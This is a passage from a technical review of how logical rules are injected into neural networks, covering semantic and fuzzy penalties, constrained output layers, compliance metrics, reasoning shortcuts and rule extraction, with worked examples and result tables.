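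Magnini and colleagues' method, KINS, leaves the original network intact and adds a small module for each rule. The module computes how true the rule's conditions are, from 0 to 1, using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". Designers can freeze a module's weights or let training change them. Either way, the link from the module to the network's output remains trainable, so the network can learn to give the rule little weight. Magnini and colleagues chose this because a rule may have exceptions. Freezing a module therefore guarantees that the network evaluates the rule as written, but the network's output can still violate the rule.

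### Penalties during training

A penalty leaves the network's structure alone and makes violations costly during training. The most principled version is the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced. It treats each output as an independent yes-or-no draw with the probability that the network gives it, and calculates the chance that the draws satisfy the rule. The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance. For the rule that exactly one of n labels holds, it is

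semantic loss = −ln [ sum over i of pᵢ × (product of (1 − pⱼ) over all other labels j) ]

Suppose the network gives three labels the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule can hold in three ways:

- only the first label: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only the second: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only the third: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. Training multiplies this by a weight that the designer chooses and adds it to the ordinary loss. If the probabilities move to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the semantic loss falls to 0.20. It would fall just as far if the 0.9 belonged to a wrong label, because the semantic loss doesn't depend on which label is correct.

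Fuzzy-logic penalties replace the probability with a degree of truth computed from the parts of the rule. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares three common definitions of "and". The product version multiplies the two values, the Gödel version takes the smaller one, and the Łukasiewicz version adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. These definitions can give very different degrees of truth for the same rule, such as "at least one label holds, and no two labels hold together".

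| Method | Truth at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Truth at ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, as in the semantic loss | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gödel | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the network gives each label a score of one third and the cut-off is 0.5, it outputs no label and breaks the rule. But the Łukasiewicz penalty is zero, so it does not lead training to correct the violation.

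The definitions also differ in how they guide training. According to the same paper, the product version gives vanishing gradients when any value approaches zero, and the Gödel version adjusts only the smallest value. The Łukasiewicz version gives no gradient unless the values add up to more than n − 1, where n is the number of conditions. Five conditions that are each 0.75 true add up to 3.75, which is below the threshold of 4, so a rule that joins them with "and" would give no gradient.

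Fuzzy penalties are popular because they take little compute. The semantic loss has to account for every combination of outputs that satisfies the rule, and 20 yes-or-no outputs have more than a million possible combinations. For the rule "exactly one output is true", a shortcut makes the number of steps proportional to the number of outputs, but complicated rules need specialised reasoning software.

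A typical fuzzy penalty appears in work by Al Machot and Al Machot (2025), in *NASP-T*, who trained language models to assign categories to reports of aviation incidents. For a rule such as "if engine failure, then emergency landing", the penalty is

max(0, p(engine failure) − p(emergency landing))

multiplied by the rule's weight. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a penalty of 0.5. If both labels have the same cut-off, a penalty of zero means that the output obeys the rule. But Al Machot and Al Machot tune the cut-offs separately. With cut-offs of 0.5 for engine failure and 0.7 for emergency landing, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 incur no penalty and still break the rule.

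A penalty acts only during training, whatever its formula. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty gives no guarantee about the outputs after training.

### Outputs that cannot break the rules

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with an allowed one, for networks whose outputs each take one of several values. Suppose a bank's network selects the type and interest rate of each loan, and a premium loan must have a fixed rate. For one customer, the network has selected a premium loan but gives a variable rate a probability of 0.5, a fixed rate 0.3 and a capped rate 0.2. The layer replaces the probabilities of the variable and fixed rates with their average, 0.4, then adds a tiny margin to the fixed rate, making it the most probable. In general, the layer selects the allowed value to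 which the network gave the highest probability.

The layer sets the outputs one at a time, so an early choice could leave a later output without any allowed value. For example, if long loans must have a variable rate and premium loans can't have one, no rate is allowed for a long premium loan. CASPER therefore combines the rules in advance and derives the restrictions they imply, in this case that a premium loan can't be long. Konathala and colleagues prove that the final output always satisfies the rules if the rules don't contradict each other. The work of combining the rules can grow exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that restrict a later one.

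The layer guarantees compliance but not accuracy. Suppose everyone who gets a loan must also get insurance, and the network gives the loan a probability of 0.51 and the insurance 0.01. If the layer processes the loan first, it grants the loan and then adds the insurance. If the two outputs were independent, that combination would have a probability of only 0.5%, compared with 48.5% for granting neither. If the layer processes the insurance first, it grants neither. Both results comply with the rule, so the order of the outputs can make a large difference to the customer that a compliance measure would miss.

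For numerical outputs, Goertzen and colleagues correct the network's answer in repeated small steps, each based on a linear approximation of the constraint. Under certain mathematical conditions, the result satisfies the constraint to within any chosen tolerance.

### Counting violations

Suppose a rule applies to 20 of 1,000 test inputs and the predictor breaks it on 2 of them. Two measures of compliance are common:

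overall compliance = 1 − violations / all inputs = 1 − 2/1,000 = 99.8%

conditional compliance = 1 − violations / inputs to which the rule applies = 1 − 2/20 = 90%

The other 980 inputs raise the overall figure, although the predictor could not have broken the rule on them. The 90% figure is the relevant one for anyone the minority-lending rule should protect, but it is much less certain because it comes from only 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even if the predictor had complied in all 20 cases, the true violation rate could be as high as 14%.

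Conditional compliance has a loophole when the rule's condition is one of the model's outputs. A classifier can avoid breaking "if engine failure, then emergency landing" by never reporting an engine failure. The rule then applies to no cases, so the formula divides zero by zero. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026), which applies rules to the relations that language models extract from documents, leaves the score undefined in such cases instead of setting it to 100%. It also reports how often they occur. When the score serves as a training reward, the paper neutralises it for these outputs, because a fixed score could teach the model to make fewer or more predictions just to change its reward.

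When a predictor must follow several rules, evaluators can measure compliance as the share of outputs that break no rule or as the share of all rule applications that are satisfied. A completed Sudoku grid with repeated digits in three of its 27 rows, columns and boxes satisfies 89% of the rules but is still invalid. Scoring whole outputs suits cases like this, where one violation makes the answer useless. Pooling rule applications is more informative when each violation does separate harm.

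Rules may also differ in importance. A weighted version of conditional compliance is

1 − (sum of weight × violations) / (sum of weight × cases to which the rule applies)

Suppose a rule with a weight of 9 applies 20 times and fails twice, and a rule with a weight of 1 applies 500 times and fails five times. Weighted compliance is 1 − 23/680, or 96.6%, while unweighted compliance is 98.7%. Weights are unavoidable when rules conflict. Matteini, Ciatto and colleagues, in *A domain-specific language for NeSy focussing on symbolic knowledge injection*, use poker as an example. A hand with two pairs also satisfies the definition of a pair. If the rules give each definition its own label, every possible answer for that hand breaks at least one rule, and the weights determine which violation is worse.

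None of these counts distinguishes a small violation from a large one. If a bank caps loans at 50,000 euros, offers of 50,001 and 90,000 euros are both violations. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) therefore also measures the average distance from each output to the nearest output that complies. In the loan example, the distances are 1 euro and 40,000 euros.

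Some rules have exceptions even in correct data, so a predictor should not comply with them perfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) scores these rules separately from strict ones. It counts violations of strict rules. For a rule with exceptions, it divides the violation rate in the predictions by the rate in the data. If the data violate a rule 1% of the time and the predictions violate it 3% of the time, the score is 3. The ratio is easy to interpret but unstable for rules that the data almost never violate, because a few violations in the predictions can produce a very large score.

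Delplanque and colleagues tested their score on a dataset of family relationships. CompGCN, a graph neural network, ranked the correct answers higher than UniKER, which combines a similar kind of learning with logical rules. Their mean reciprocal ranks, which would be 1 if the correct answer always came first, were 0.912 and 0.874 respectively. But CompGCN broke each strict rule 426 times on average, compared with 62.5 for UniKER.

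The averages hide large differences between rules. One rule says that if X is Y's brother and Y is Z's sister, then X is Z's brother. In one run, CompGCN violated it in 1,160 of 4,626 cases (25%) and UniKER in 35 of 3,158 (1%). On a rule about aunts, CompGCN had fewer violations, 6 in 662 cases compared with UniKER's 27 in 1,013. The score also checks each prediction against the known facts separately, so it can't detect two predictions that contradict only each other.

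Like fidelity, compliance depends on the evaluation distribution. If the minority-lending rule applied to 200 of next year's 1,000 applicants instead of 20, and the predictor still broke it 10% of the time, overall compliance would fall from 99.8% to 98%. Conditional compliance would still be 90%, but it could change too if the new applicants differed from the old ones in other ways. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of symbolic checks, argues that a network trained only on data may often obey rules but is never certain to, partly because new inputs with many features nearly always lie outside the range of the training data.

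Testing for this is fairly easy because measuring compliance, like measuring fidelity, doesn't require true labels. The bank can generate thousands of artificial applicants to whom the rule applies, including unusual ones, and count the violations, although these applicants may be as unrealistic as those in Burger's experiments. A constrained output layer doesn't need such a test for rules that concern only its outputs, because it guarantees compliance for every input.

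### Compliance with penalties and constrained outputs

Al Machot and Al Machot found that penalties can remove most, but not all, violations. After ordinary training, DistilBERT, a small and fairly old language model, broke the rules 323 times on the test reports, or about 0.046 times per report. A penalty weight of 0.5 removed nearly 70% of the violations, and a weight of 0.9 left 44, a reduction of 86%. They report no substantial loss in the F1 score. With the larger DeBERTa-v3, which began with 1,159 violations, weights of 0.5 or more did lower F1. These networks also trained on extra examples with labels that the rules implied, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the reductions.

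Penalties may make little difference where the model can already learn the rule from the data. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models wrote the rules. When those rules were equivalent to the correct ones, adding a semantic loss changed the average F1 by between 0 and 0.02. The gains were larger on heavily constrained tasks such as Sudoku (0.11 to 0.15). These gains are in predictive performance, so they are only indirect evidence of compliance.

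Konathala and colleagues compared networks with and without their output layer on a path-finding task. The network takes a map from the game Warcraft II as input and must output the route with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite one. A route complies if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal.

| Network | Valid, 12×12 map | Cheapest, 12×12 map | Valid, 30×30 map | Cheapest, 30×30 map |
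|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Layer in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Layer added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Layer throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

When the layer was removed after training, the network broke the rules about as often as one trained without it. Adding the layer to an already trained network produced nearly all of the gain in compliance. So training with the layer seems to have taught the network very little about the rules, and compliance came almost entirely from the layer correcting the outputs.

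The table also shows that, although the layer produces more correct answers overall, users can no longer recognise failures by their broken rules. Without the layer, 96% of the valid routes on the small map were also the cheapest, so a valid route was very probably right and an invalid one was obviously wrong. With the layer, every route is valid, but 21% on the small map and 88% on the large map are not the cheapest.

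Correcting outputs to follow rules can also make them less accurate. Buleshnyi and colleagues generated artificial tasks with yes-or-no outputs and rules made of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. They compared an ordinary network with three alternatives. The first, CCN+, is a layer that adjusts the outputs one at a time, much as CASPER does. The second is a solver that finds the compliant combination that changes the fewest outputs. The third is a sequential network, which is not given the rules but predicts each output using the earlier ones.

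| Clauses per output | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, sequential network | Accuracy change, CCN+ | Accuracy change, solver | Accuracy change, sequential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 1.1% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

CCN+ and the solver both guarantee full compliance, but only the solver clearly improved accuracy. The changes in accuracy with CCN+ could be due to chance. In a separate test with 16,000 training examples, CCN+ was 1.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network, with a standard error of 0.6.

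The sequential network was the most accurate and almost never broke the rules, although no rules had been injected into it. High compliance on test data is therefore weak evidence that an injection method worked, unless the comparison includes a good network without injected rules. The sequential network's compliance is also not guaranteed, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to the network.

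### Accuracy in place of compliance

Much of the literature on injection doesn't report compliance at all. Agiollo, Rafanelli and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic knowledge injection meets intelligent agents*, describe the usual practice as measuring

gain = performance of the network with the rules − performance of the network without them

where performance is accuracy or a similar score. They consider this too narrow and propose four more measures, which they call quality-of-service metrics. These are the savings in memory, energy, response time and training data that result from injecting the rules. All four may matter to someone running a network on a phone. But none of them measures whether the network obeys the rules, even though Agiollo and colleagues describe injection as making predictors behave consistently with symbolic knowledge.

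*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) says that, similarly, most studies on predicting what students know report accuracy or a related score and rarely check whether predictions are consistent over time.

The KINS experiments show how far accuracy and compliance can diverge. Magnini and colleagues injected experts' rules for finding two kinds of splice junction in 3,190 DNA sequences, and a rule that assigns all other sequences to "neither". Accuracy rose from 94.8% without the rules to 95.0% with them, a tiny gain that was statistically significant over 30 repetitions. KBANN reached 93.2% with the same rules.

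Magnini and colleagues don't report compliance, but their figures imply an upper limit. The rules alone classify only 62% of the sequences correctly, mainly because they miss 96% of one kind of junction and 62% of the other. A network that classifies 95% correctly must therefore contradict the rules on at least 33% of the sequences. Low compliance was desirable here. Most of the rules' errors come from the "neither" rule, since the experts' own rules apply to just 354 sequences and are right on 92% of them. Overall accuracy doesn't measure whether the network follows the experts' rules on those 354 sequences.

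### A clinical protocol as the standard

A 2024 study by Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, measured something closer to compliance. It used records of 768 women from the Pima population in the United States, which has a high rate of diabetes, and two rules based on public health guidelines:

1. If body mass index is at least 30 and blood glucose is at least 126, predict diabetes.
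2. If body mass index is at most 25 and blood glucose is at most 100, predict no diabetes.

The protocol gives no answer for anyone else. Sirocchi and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way. They trained another with errors counting 2.5 times as much on women whom the protocol classifies correctly. They then measured relative accuracy, the share of the protocol's correct answers that the network also gets right.

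| Measure | Ordinary network | Network with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Share of diabetes cases found | 59.9% | 68.9% |
| Share of diabetes predictions that were right | 68.4% | 65.7% |
| Relative accuracy | 90.3% | 96.5% |

Accuracy barely changed, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Relative accuracy rose by more than six points, so the network with the protocol made far fewer errors that a doctor following the rules would have avoided. A hospital deciding whether to replace its protocol would find this useful and could not learn it from accuracy alone.

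The whole gain came from the diabetes rule, since both networks already matched every correct "no diabetes" answer. The network with the protocol also predicted diabetes more often overall. Lowering the ordinary network's cut-off for predicting diabetes might have had a similar effect, but the study doesn't test this.

Relative accuracy also differs from compliance because it ignores the cases where the protocol is wrong. Suppose the protocol applies to 100 women and is right about 70. A network that agrees with it on 68 of those 70 and on none of the other 30 has a relative accuracy of 97% but a compliance of 68%. Doctors would probably prefer that network to one that copied the protocol's mistakes. But a regulator checking whether a bank's predictor obeys a lending law would not accept a measure that ignores some violations.

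Giving more weight to errors on cases the protocol gets right kept raising relative accuracy, but ordinary accuracy peaked early. It fell below the ordinary network's once those errors counted more than three times as much as others.

Sirocchi and colleagues also tested whether the networks reached their predictions by rules similar to the protocol's. They extracted a decision tree from each network and compared the tree's rule for each woman with the protocol's. They divided each feature into intervals at every threshold in the rules and recorded which intervals each rule allows. If body mass index and glucose each have three intervals, the protocol's diabetes rule allows only the highest interval of each. An extracted rule that requires high glucose but ignores body mass index also allows the two lower body mass index intervals. The two rules therefore match on four of the six intervals,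 which gives a similarity of 0.67.

At every size from 2 to 12 rules, the trees from the network with the protocol were more similar to the protocol than the other network's trees were, even among women for whom both networks and the protocol gave the right answer. This is indirect evidence about the networks, because the trees agreed with them on somewhat more than 85% of cases and, like the bank's pension rule, may give the same answer for a different reason.

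## Why a trained predictor departs from injected rules

Unless a constrained output layer enforces the rules, a trained predictor may break them even when the designers have encoded them correctly.

### Labels that contradict the rules

A penalty makes violations costly, but fitting the training labels may reduce the loss by more than the penalty adds. Suppose a rule says that applicants in a certain group must get a loan, but the bank approved only 30% of them in the past. If the network has no way to tell these applicants apart, it gives them all the same probability p of approval. With a semantic loss of weight μ, the average loss for the group is

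loss = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p) − μ ln p

The first two terms measure the fit to the labels and the third is the penalty. The loss is lowest at

p = (0.3 + μ) / (1 + μ)

With a rule weight of 0.1, the predicted probability of approval, p, is 0.36, so the network refuses the whole group and breaks the rule every time, even though training has fully minimised the loss. The network approves the group only if the weight is above 0.4. Real data contain many groups with different approval rates, so violations usually fall gradually as the weight rises, as they did in Al Machot and Al Machot's work on aviation reports.

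Putting the rules into the starting weights, as KBANN does, gives even less protection, because training changes the weights wherever the labels conflict with the rules. For example, the rule "If income is at least 40 and debt is below 10, approve" becomes a unit with two weights of 4 and a threshold of 6. An applicant with high income and high debt produces an activation of 0.12, which means refusal. If the label is "approve", the error is 0.88. With the usual loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises the income weight by 0.088 and lowers the threshold by the same amount. After 15 such steps, with no examples pulling the other way, the income weight is about 5.05 and the threshold about 4.95. A high income is now enough for approval, whatever the debt.

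Rules can also weaken when no label contradicts them. Towell and Shavlik trained their KBANN networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to make the trained networks easier to interpret. A rule's links then stay strong only if training on the examples continually reinforces them.

### Compliance by avoiding the rule's condition

A predictor can obey "if engine failure, then emergency landing" simply by not reporting engine failures, and a penalty can push it in that direction. Write a for the probability of an engine failure and b for that of an emergency landing. The semantic loss for this rule is

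−ln(1 − a(1 − b))

Lowering a reduces this loss (1 − b)/a times as fast as raising b by the same amount. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the ratio is 3, so the penalty mostly trains the network to stop reporting engine failures. The ratio grows as a gets smaller, so rare conditions are especially likely to go unreported.

When the training reports have correct labels for engine failure, the ordinary loss discourages the predictor from satisfying a rule by failing to report its condition. On unlabelled reports, only the penalty for breaking the rule applies. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* calls cases where a model satisfies the constraints without achieving the intended task "constraint satisfaction shortcuts". It proposes encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix as a remedy. A quick check is to compare how often the predictor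 reports the condition with how often it occurs in the labels. If 2% of reports involve an engine failure and the predictor finds one in only 0.5%, its high compliance is not very reassuring.

### Inputs outside the training data

Training can penalize a predictor for breaking the rules only on the inputs used in training. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if a penalty such as the semantic loss is exactly zero in training, it may not be zero on new inputs.

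The bank's original neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose that every training applicant with an income of at least 40 and a debt below 10 has spent at least five years in the current job. Their scores are all above

0.05 × 40 − 0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 − 2 = 0

so the neuron approves them all and complies perfectly with the rule that it should. But applicant C, with an income of 42, a debt of 9 and only one year in the job, also meets the rule's conditions, and the neuron refuses. It had never learned the rule. It had learned a weighted sum that happened to agree with the rule on the applicants in the training data.

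### Corrections and unwanted departures

Sometimes the rules are wrong and training is supposed to change them. Towell and Shavlik started from experts' rules that classified only 50% of the examples correctly on the promoter task and 61% on the splice-junction task. An accurate network therefore had to contradict the rules often, as in the KINS experiments.

True labels help separate corrections to a rule from unwanted departures. Suppose a rule applies to 200 test cases and the predictor breaks it on 30, for a conditional compliance of 85%. If the predictor matches the true label in 24 of those 30 cases and the rule matches it in the other six, training has mostly improved on the rule. The six cases may show that part of the rule was worth keeping.

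This test makes sense for a rule that describes the world, like an expert's guess about DNA, but not for one that sets how the bank must behave. If a law protects a minority from unfair refusals, past decisions may contain the discrimination it forbids, and a "correction" to the rule based on those labels would violate the law. The designer has to decide which kind of rule it is before training, because the loss treats both kinds alike.

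Wrong labels in the training data can also make a predictor depart from a correct rule. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques* (Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much performance an injection method loses as the training data deteriorate. This tracks performance, so it doesn't show whether the network still obeys the rules.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

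In many injected predictors, a neural network first turns the input into concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and fixed rules then derive an answer from them. The training data usually label the answers but not the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full analysis of reasoning shortcuts. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a model that fits the training answers as well as any model can, but whose concepts don't match the true ones.

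The exclusive-or of two bits is the simplest example. The input is a pair of images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True digits | Digits according to the network | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
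| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network misclassifies every digit, yet every answer is correct and follows from the rule, so accuracy and compliance are both 100%. More training data can't help, because the table already contains every possible pair.

A network that processes both images at once could map the four pairs of digits to pairs of concepts in 4⁴, or 256, ways. The answers stay correct as long as each pair maps to a pair with the same exclusive-or. That leaves two options for each pair and so 2⁴, or 16, mappings, of which one is intended and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network processes each image separately, it can only keep the digits, swap them, or always output the same digit. The last option gives wrong answers, so swapping is the only shortcut. Replacing exclusive-or with addition removes that shortcut too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

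Marconato and colleagues tested networks on three bits, where the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits changes the answer, so that swap isn't a shortcut, but a network that reads the bits together still has 65,535 shortcuts. They tested the semantic loss, DeepProbLog, which adds a layer of probabilistic logic, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. The training data covered every combination of bits. Every run that fitted the answers almost perfectly had learned a shortcut, but none had when the networks processed each bit separately. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, again with every pair in the training data, 83% to 100% of the runs learned shortcuts if the networks processed the digits together, and none did if they processed them separately.

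A shortcut may be harmless if only the answers matter, but it causes problems when someone reuses the concepts or reads them as an explanation. Under the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. If engineers install the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road. Formal verification wouldn't necessarily catch this, because a proof that the vehicle stops whenever "pedestrian" is true gives little assurance of safety if that concept doesn't detect pedestrians.

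### When shortcuts arise and how to prevent them

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine which shortcuts are possible:

- the rules, which may allow the same answer to follow from several combinations of concepts;
- the training data, which may leave out combinations that would expose a wrong concept;
- the training objective, which may reward correct answers without penalising wrong concepts;
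- the network's architecture, which may be flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping.

Changing any one of these can help. The overview by Marconato and colleagues illustrates a change to the data with a network that learns addition from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut in which each digit is always read as the same number. The first new sum fixes the value of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

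Training on extra tasks works in a similar way, by adding rules that the same concepts must satisfy. In one of the 2023 experiments, networks that learned only sums had an F1 score on the concepts of about 0 out of 100, while networks that learned sums and products together scored at least 98. Another remedy, reconstruction, requires the network to redraw the input from its concepts. This prevents it from merging two digits into one concept, but a network that consistently swaps 0 and 1 can still redraw both.

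Changing how the rules are injected is less promising. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts are possible whenever the rules allow a model to reach a correct answer from wrong concepts, and that softening the rules with fuzzy logic usually preserves these shortcuts.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, which can be expensive. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried using very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a concept's prototype is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. A new image gets a high probability for a concept if its numbers are close to that concept's prototype. They compared this method with ordinary DeepProbLog and with a version whose network had first been trained on the same labelled images.

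| Task | Ordinary DeepProbLog | Trained first on the labelled images | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving scenes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The figures are F1 scores for the concepts. The first two tasks used one labelled image per concept, and the version in the middle column also used more than 150 altered copies of these images. On the coloured shapes, nearly all of the gain came from the labels, and prototypes added little. On the digits, prototypes made a large difference. The driving scenes remained difficult even with 126 labelled images, and I wouldn't rely on a concept with an F1 of 0.16 in a car.

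Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested CCN+, the layer that guarantees compliance by adjusting the outputs. On the digit task, its concepts were right 3% of the time without prototypes and 96% with them. Guaranteeing that the outputs obey the rules therefore doesn't ensure that the concepts have their intended meanings. The prototypes depend on an example of each concept. When two of the concepts in the coloured-shape task had no labelled image, DeepProbLog's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.42.

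Designers can look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a given set of constraints admits shortcuts and how much computation it takes to find out. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, one requirement for avoiding shortcuts is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. Exclusive-or fails this requirement. Meeting it does not rule out shortcuts, but the overview also describes a logic-programming procedure that can certify that none exist.

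If some shortcuts remain, the predictor can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. One method trains several networks and encourages them to find different shortcuts. On exclusive-or, some would read a 1 correctly and others would read it as a 0, so their average prediction would be close to 50%. On the driving task, they would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. People could then label only the doubtful concepts.

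The problem gets harder when training can also revise the rules. The network can then learn wrong concepts together with wrong rules that compensate for them, and according to the overview, these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Labelling the concepts may correct them but leave the wrong rules in place.

### Injecting, training and extracting again

Towell and Shavlik wanted training to revise the rules, so they needed to see the revisions. Their 1991 method puts the experts' rules into a network, trains it on examples, and extracts a new rule set. The network for promoters had about 3,000 links, but the extracted rules fit into a short table.

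A biologist can understand how the new rules differ from the old ones. Originally, a DNA sequence counted as a promoter if it passed tests for "contact" and "conformation", and contact required matches in two regions called minus-35 and minus-10. The new rules keep the two regions but drop the conformation test. The original rules also required exact matches, such as the letters CTTGAC starting at a specific position, whereas many of the new ones add points for partial matches and subtract points for letters that count against a promoter.

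In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) instead start with an ordinary trained network, fit a decision tree to its outputs, and convert the tree into rules. They remove the rules that contribute least and build the rest into a new network as fixed rules. They describe no further training, so the new network cannot depart from those rules.

| Dataset | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy of all extracted rules | Accuracy of selected rules | Possible fidelity of selected rules |
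|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) | 86% to 98% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) | 50% to 96% |

Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report a value for it. The last column therefore gives only the range of fidelity values that the accuracies allow. For diabetes, the low end of that range is what a coin toss would achieve.

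Removing rules raised accuracy, but it didn't necessarily bring the rules closer to the original network. On the breast cancer data, one selection method kept 11 rules and reached 92% accuracy, another kept five and reached 90%, and a third kept four and reached 92%. The first method removed rule 5 as harmful, but the second kept it. The gains are also small. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 171 patients, so an improvement from 89% to 92% means only five or six more patients classified correctly. If the search for harmful rules used those same patients, as the matching figures suggest, part of the improvement is probably due to chance.

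### Separating the predictor's changes from the extractor's errors

When the extracted rules differ from the injected ones, the predictor may have departed from the injected rules, or the extracted rules may be an inaccurate description of it. Suppose the two rule sets give different answers on 8% of test cases, and the extracted rules have a fidelity of 95%. The predictor could then depart from the injected rules on 3% to 13% of cases, which is the 8% difference minus or plus the extractor's 5% error.

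Running all three on the same cases resolves this. For 1,000 cases with two possible answers, the counts might be:

| Injected and extracted rules | Predictor | Cases | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | agrees with both | 900 | no change |
| Different answers | agrees with extracted rules | 50 | real change, correctly extracted |
| Different answers | agrees with injected rules | 30 | extraction error |
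| Same answer | disagrees with both | 20 | real change that extraction missed |

The predictor departs from the injected rules on 70 cases, or 7%. An analyst who compared only the injected and extracted rules would see 80 changes, 30 of which never happened, and would miss 20 that did. Extraction is useful for finding out what kind of change took place, but it isn't needed to measure the rate of departure, because the injected rules can be compared directly with the predictor.

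The extractor's error matters in practice. In Towell and Shavlik's later experiments, the m-of-n rules for splice junctions disagreed with the network on 7% of the training examples. Extracting rules from the network before training would be a useful control. The untrained network still follows the injected rules, so any difference between the injected and extracted rules must come from the extractor. However, the error may grow after training if more units take intermediate values.

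A second method can also help show whether the data or the extractor caused a rule to disappear. Towell and Shavlik compared their results with those of EITHER, which edits rules directly without using a network. EITHER dropped the same promoter rules, which is good evidence that the data made them unnecessary.

None of these comparisons detects a change in what a concept means. Towell and Shavlik assumed no such change occurred, and they report that inspecting their trained networks supported this assumption. But if the unit for "minus-35" had started responding to something else, the extracted rule would still use the old name and could still match the network's answers. Detecting this would require examples labeled for the concept itself, as it does for the swapped digits.

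## How much fidelity each use requires

A rule set with 94% fidelity may be more than enough for one purpose and useless for another. Zhou argued in 2004 that people extract rules from neural networks with two different goals. Some want a readable model that predicts well, and use the network only as a tool for finding one. Others want to understand the network itself. Zhou would ignore fidelity when judging a readable predictor, and ignore accuracy when judging an explanation of a network.

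Fidelity and accuracy conflict on the cases that the network gets wrong, because the rules can match either the network or the true label, but not both. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and had met it with an earlier algorithm. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another gave the reverse, and the 1995 criteria offered no way to choose between them.

A short calculation shows how severe the conflict can be. A case that the network gets right can count towards both of the rules' scores, but a case it gets wrong can count towards only one. If the network's error rate is e, then

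fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e

When a predictor has a 10% error rate, as the bank's does, the fidelity and accuracy of the extracted rules can add up to at most 190%. Many extracted rule sets are well below the limit for their predictor. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree had 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy, a total of 175.9%, while the limit given the network's error rate was 184.5%. A better tree could have improved both scores. Rules have to trade fidelity against accuracy only once they match the network in nearly every case it gets right.

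*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example of high fidelity alongside poor prediction. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and compared it with two linear formulas, one fitted to the costs and the other to the network's outputs.

| Model | R² against the network | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the costs | not reported | 0.78 |
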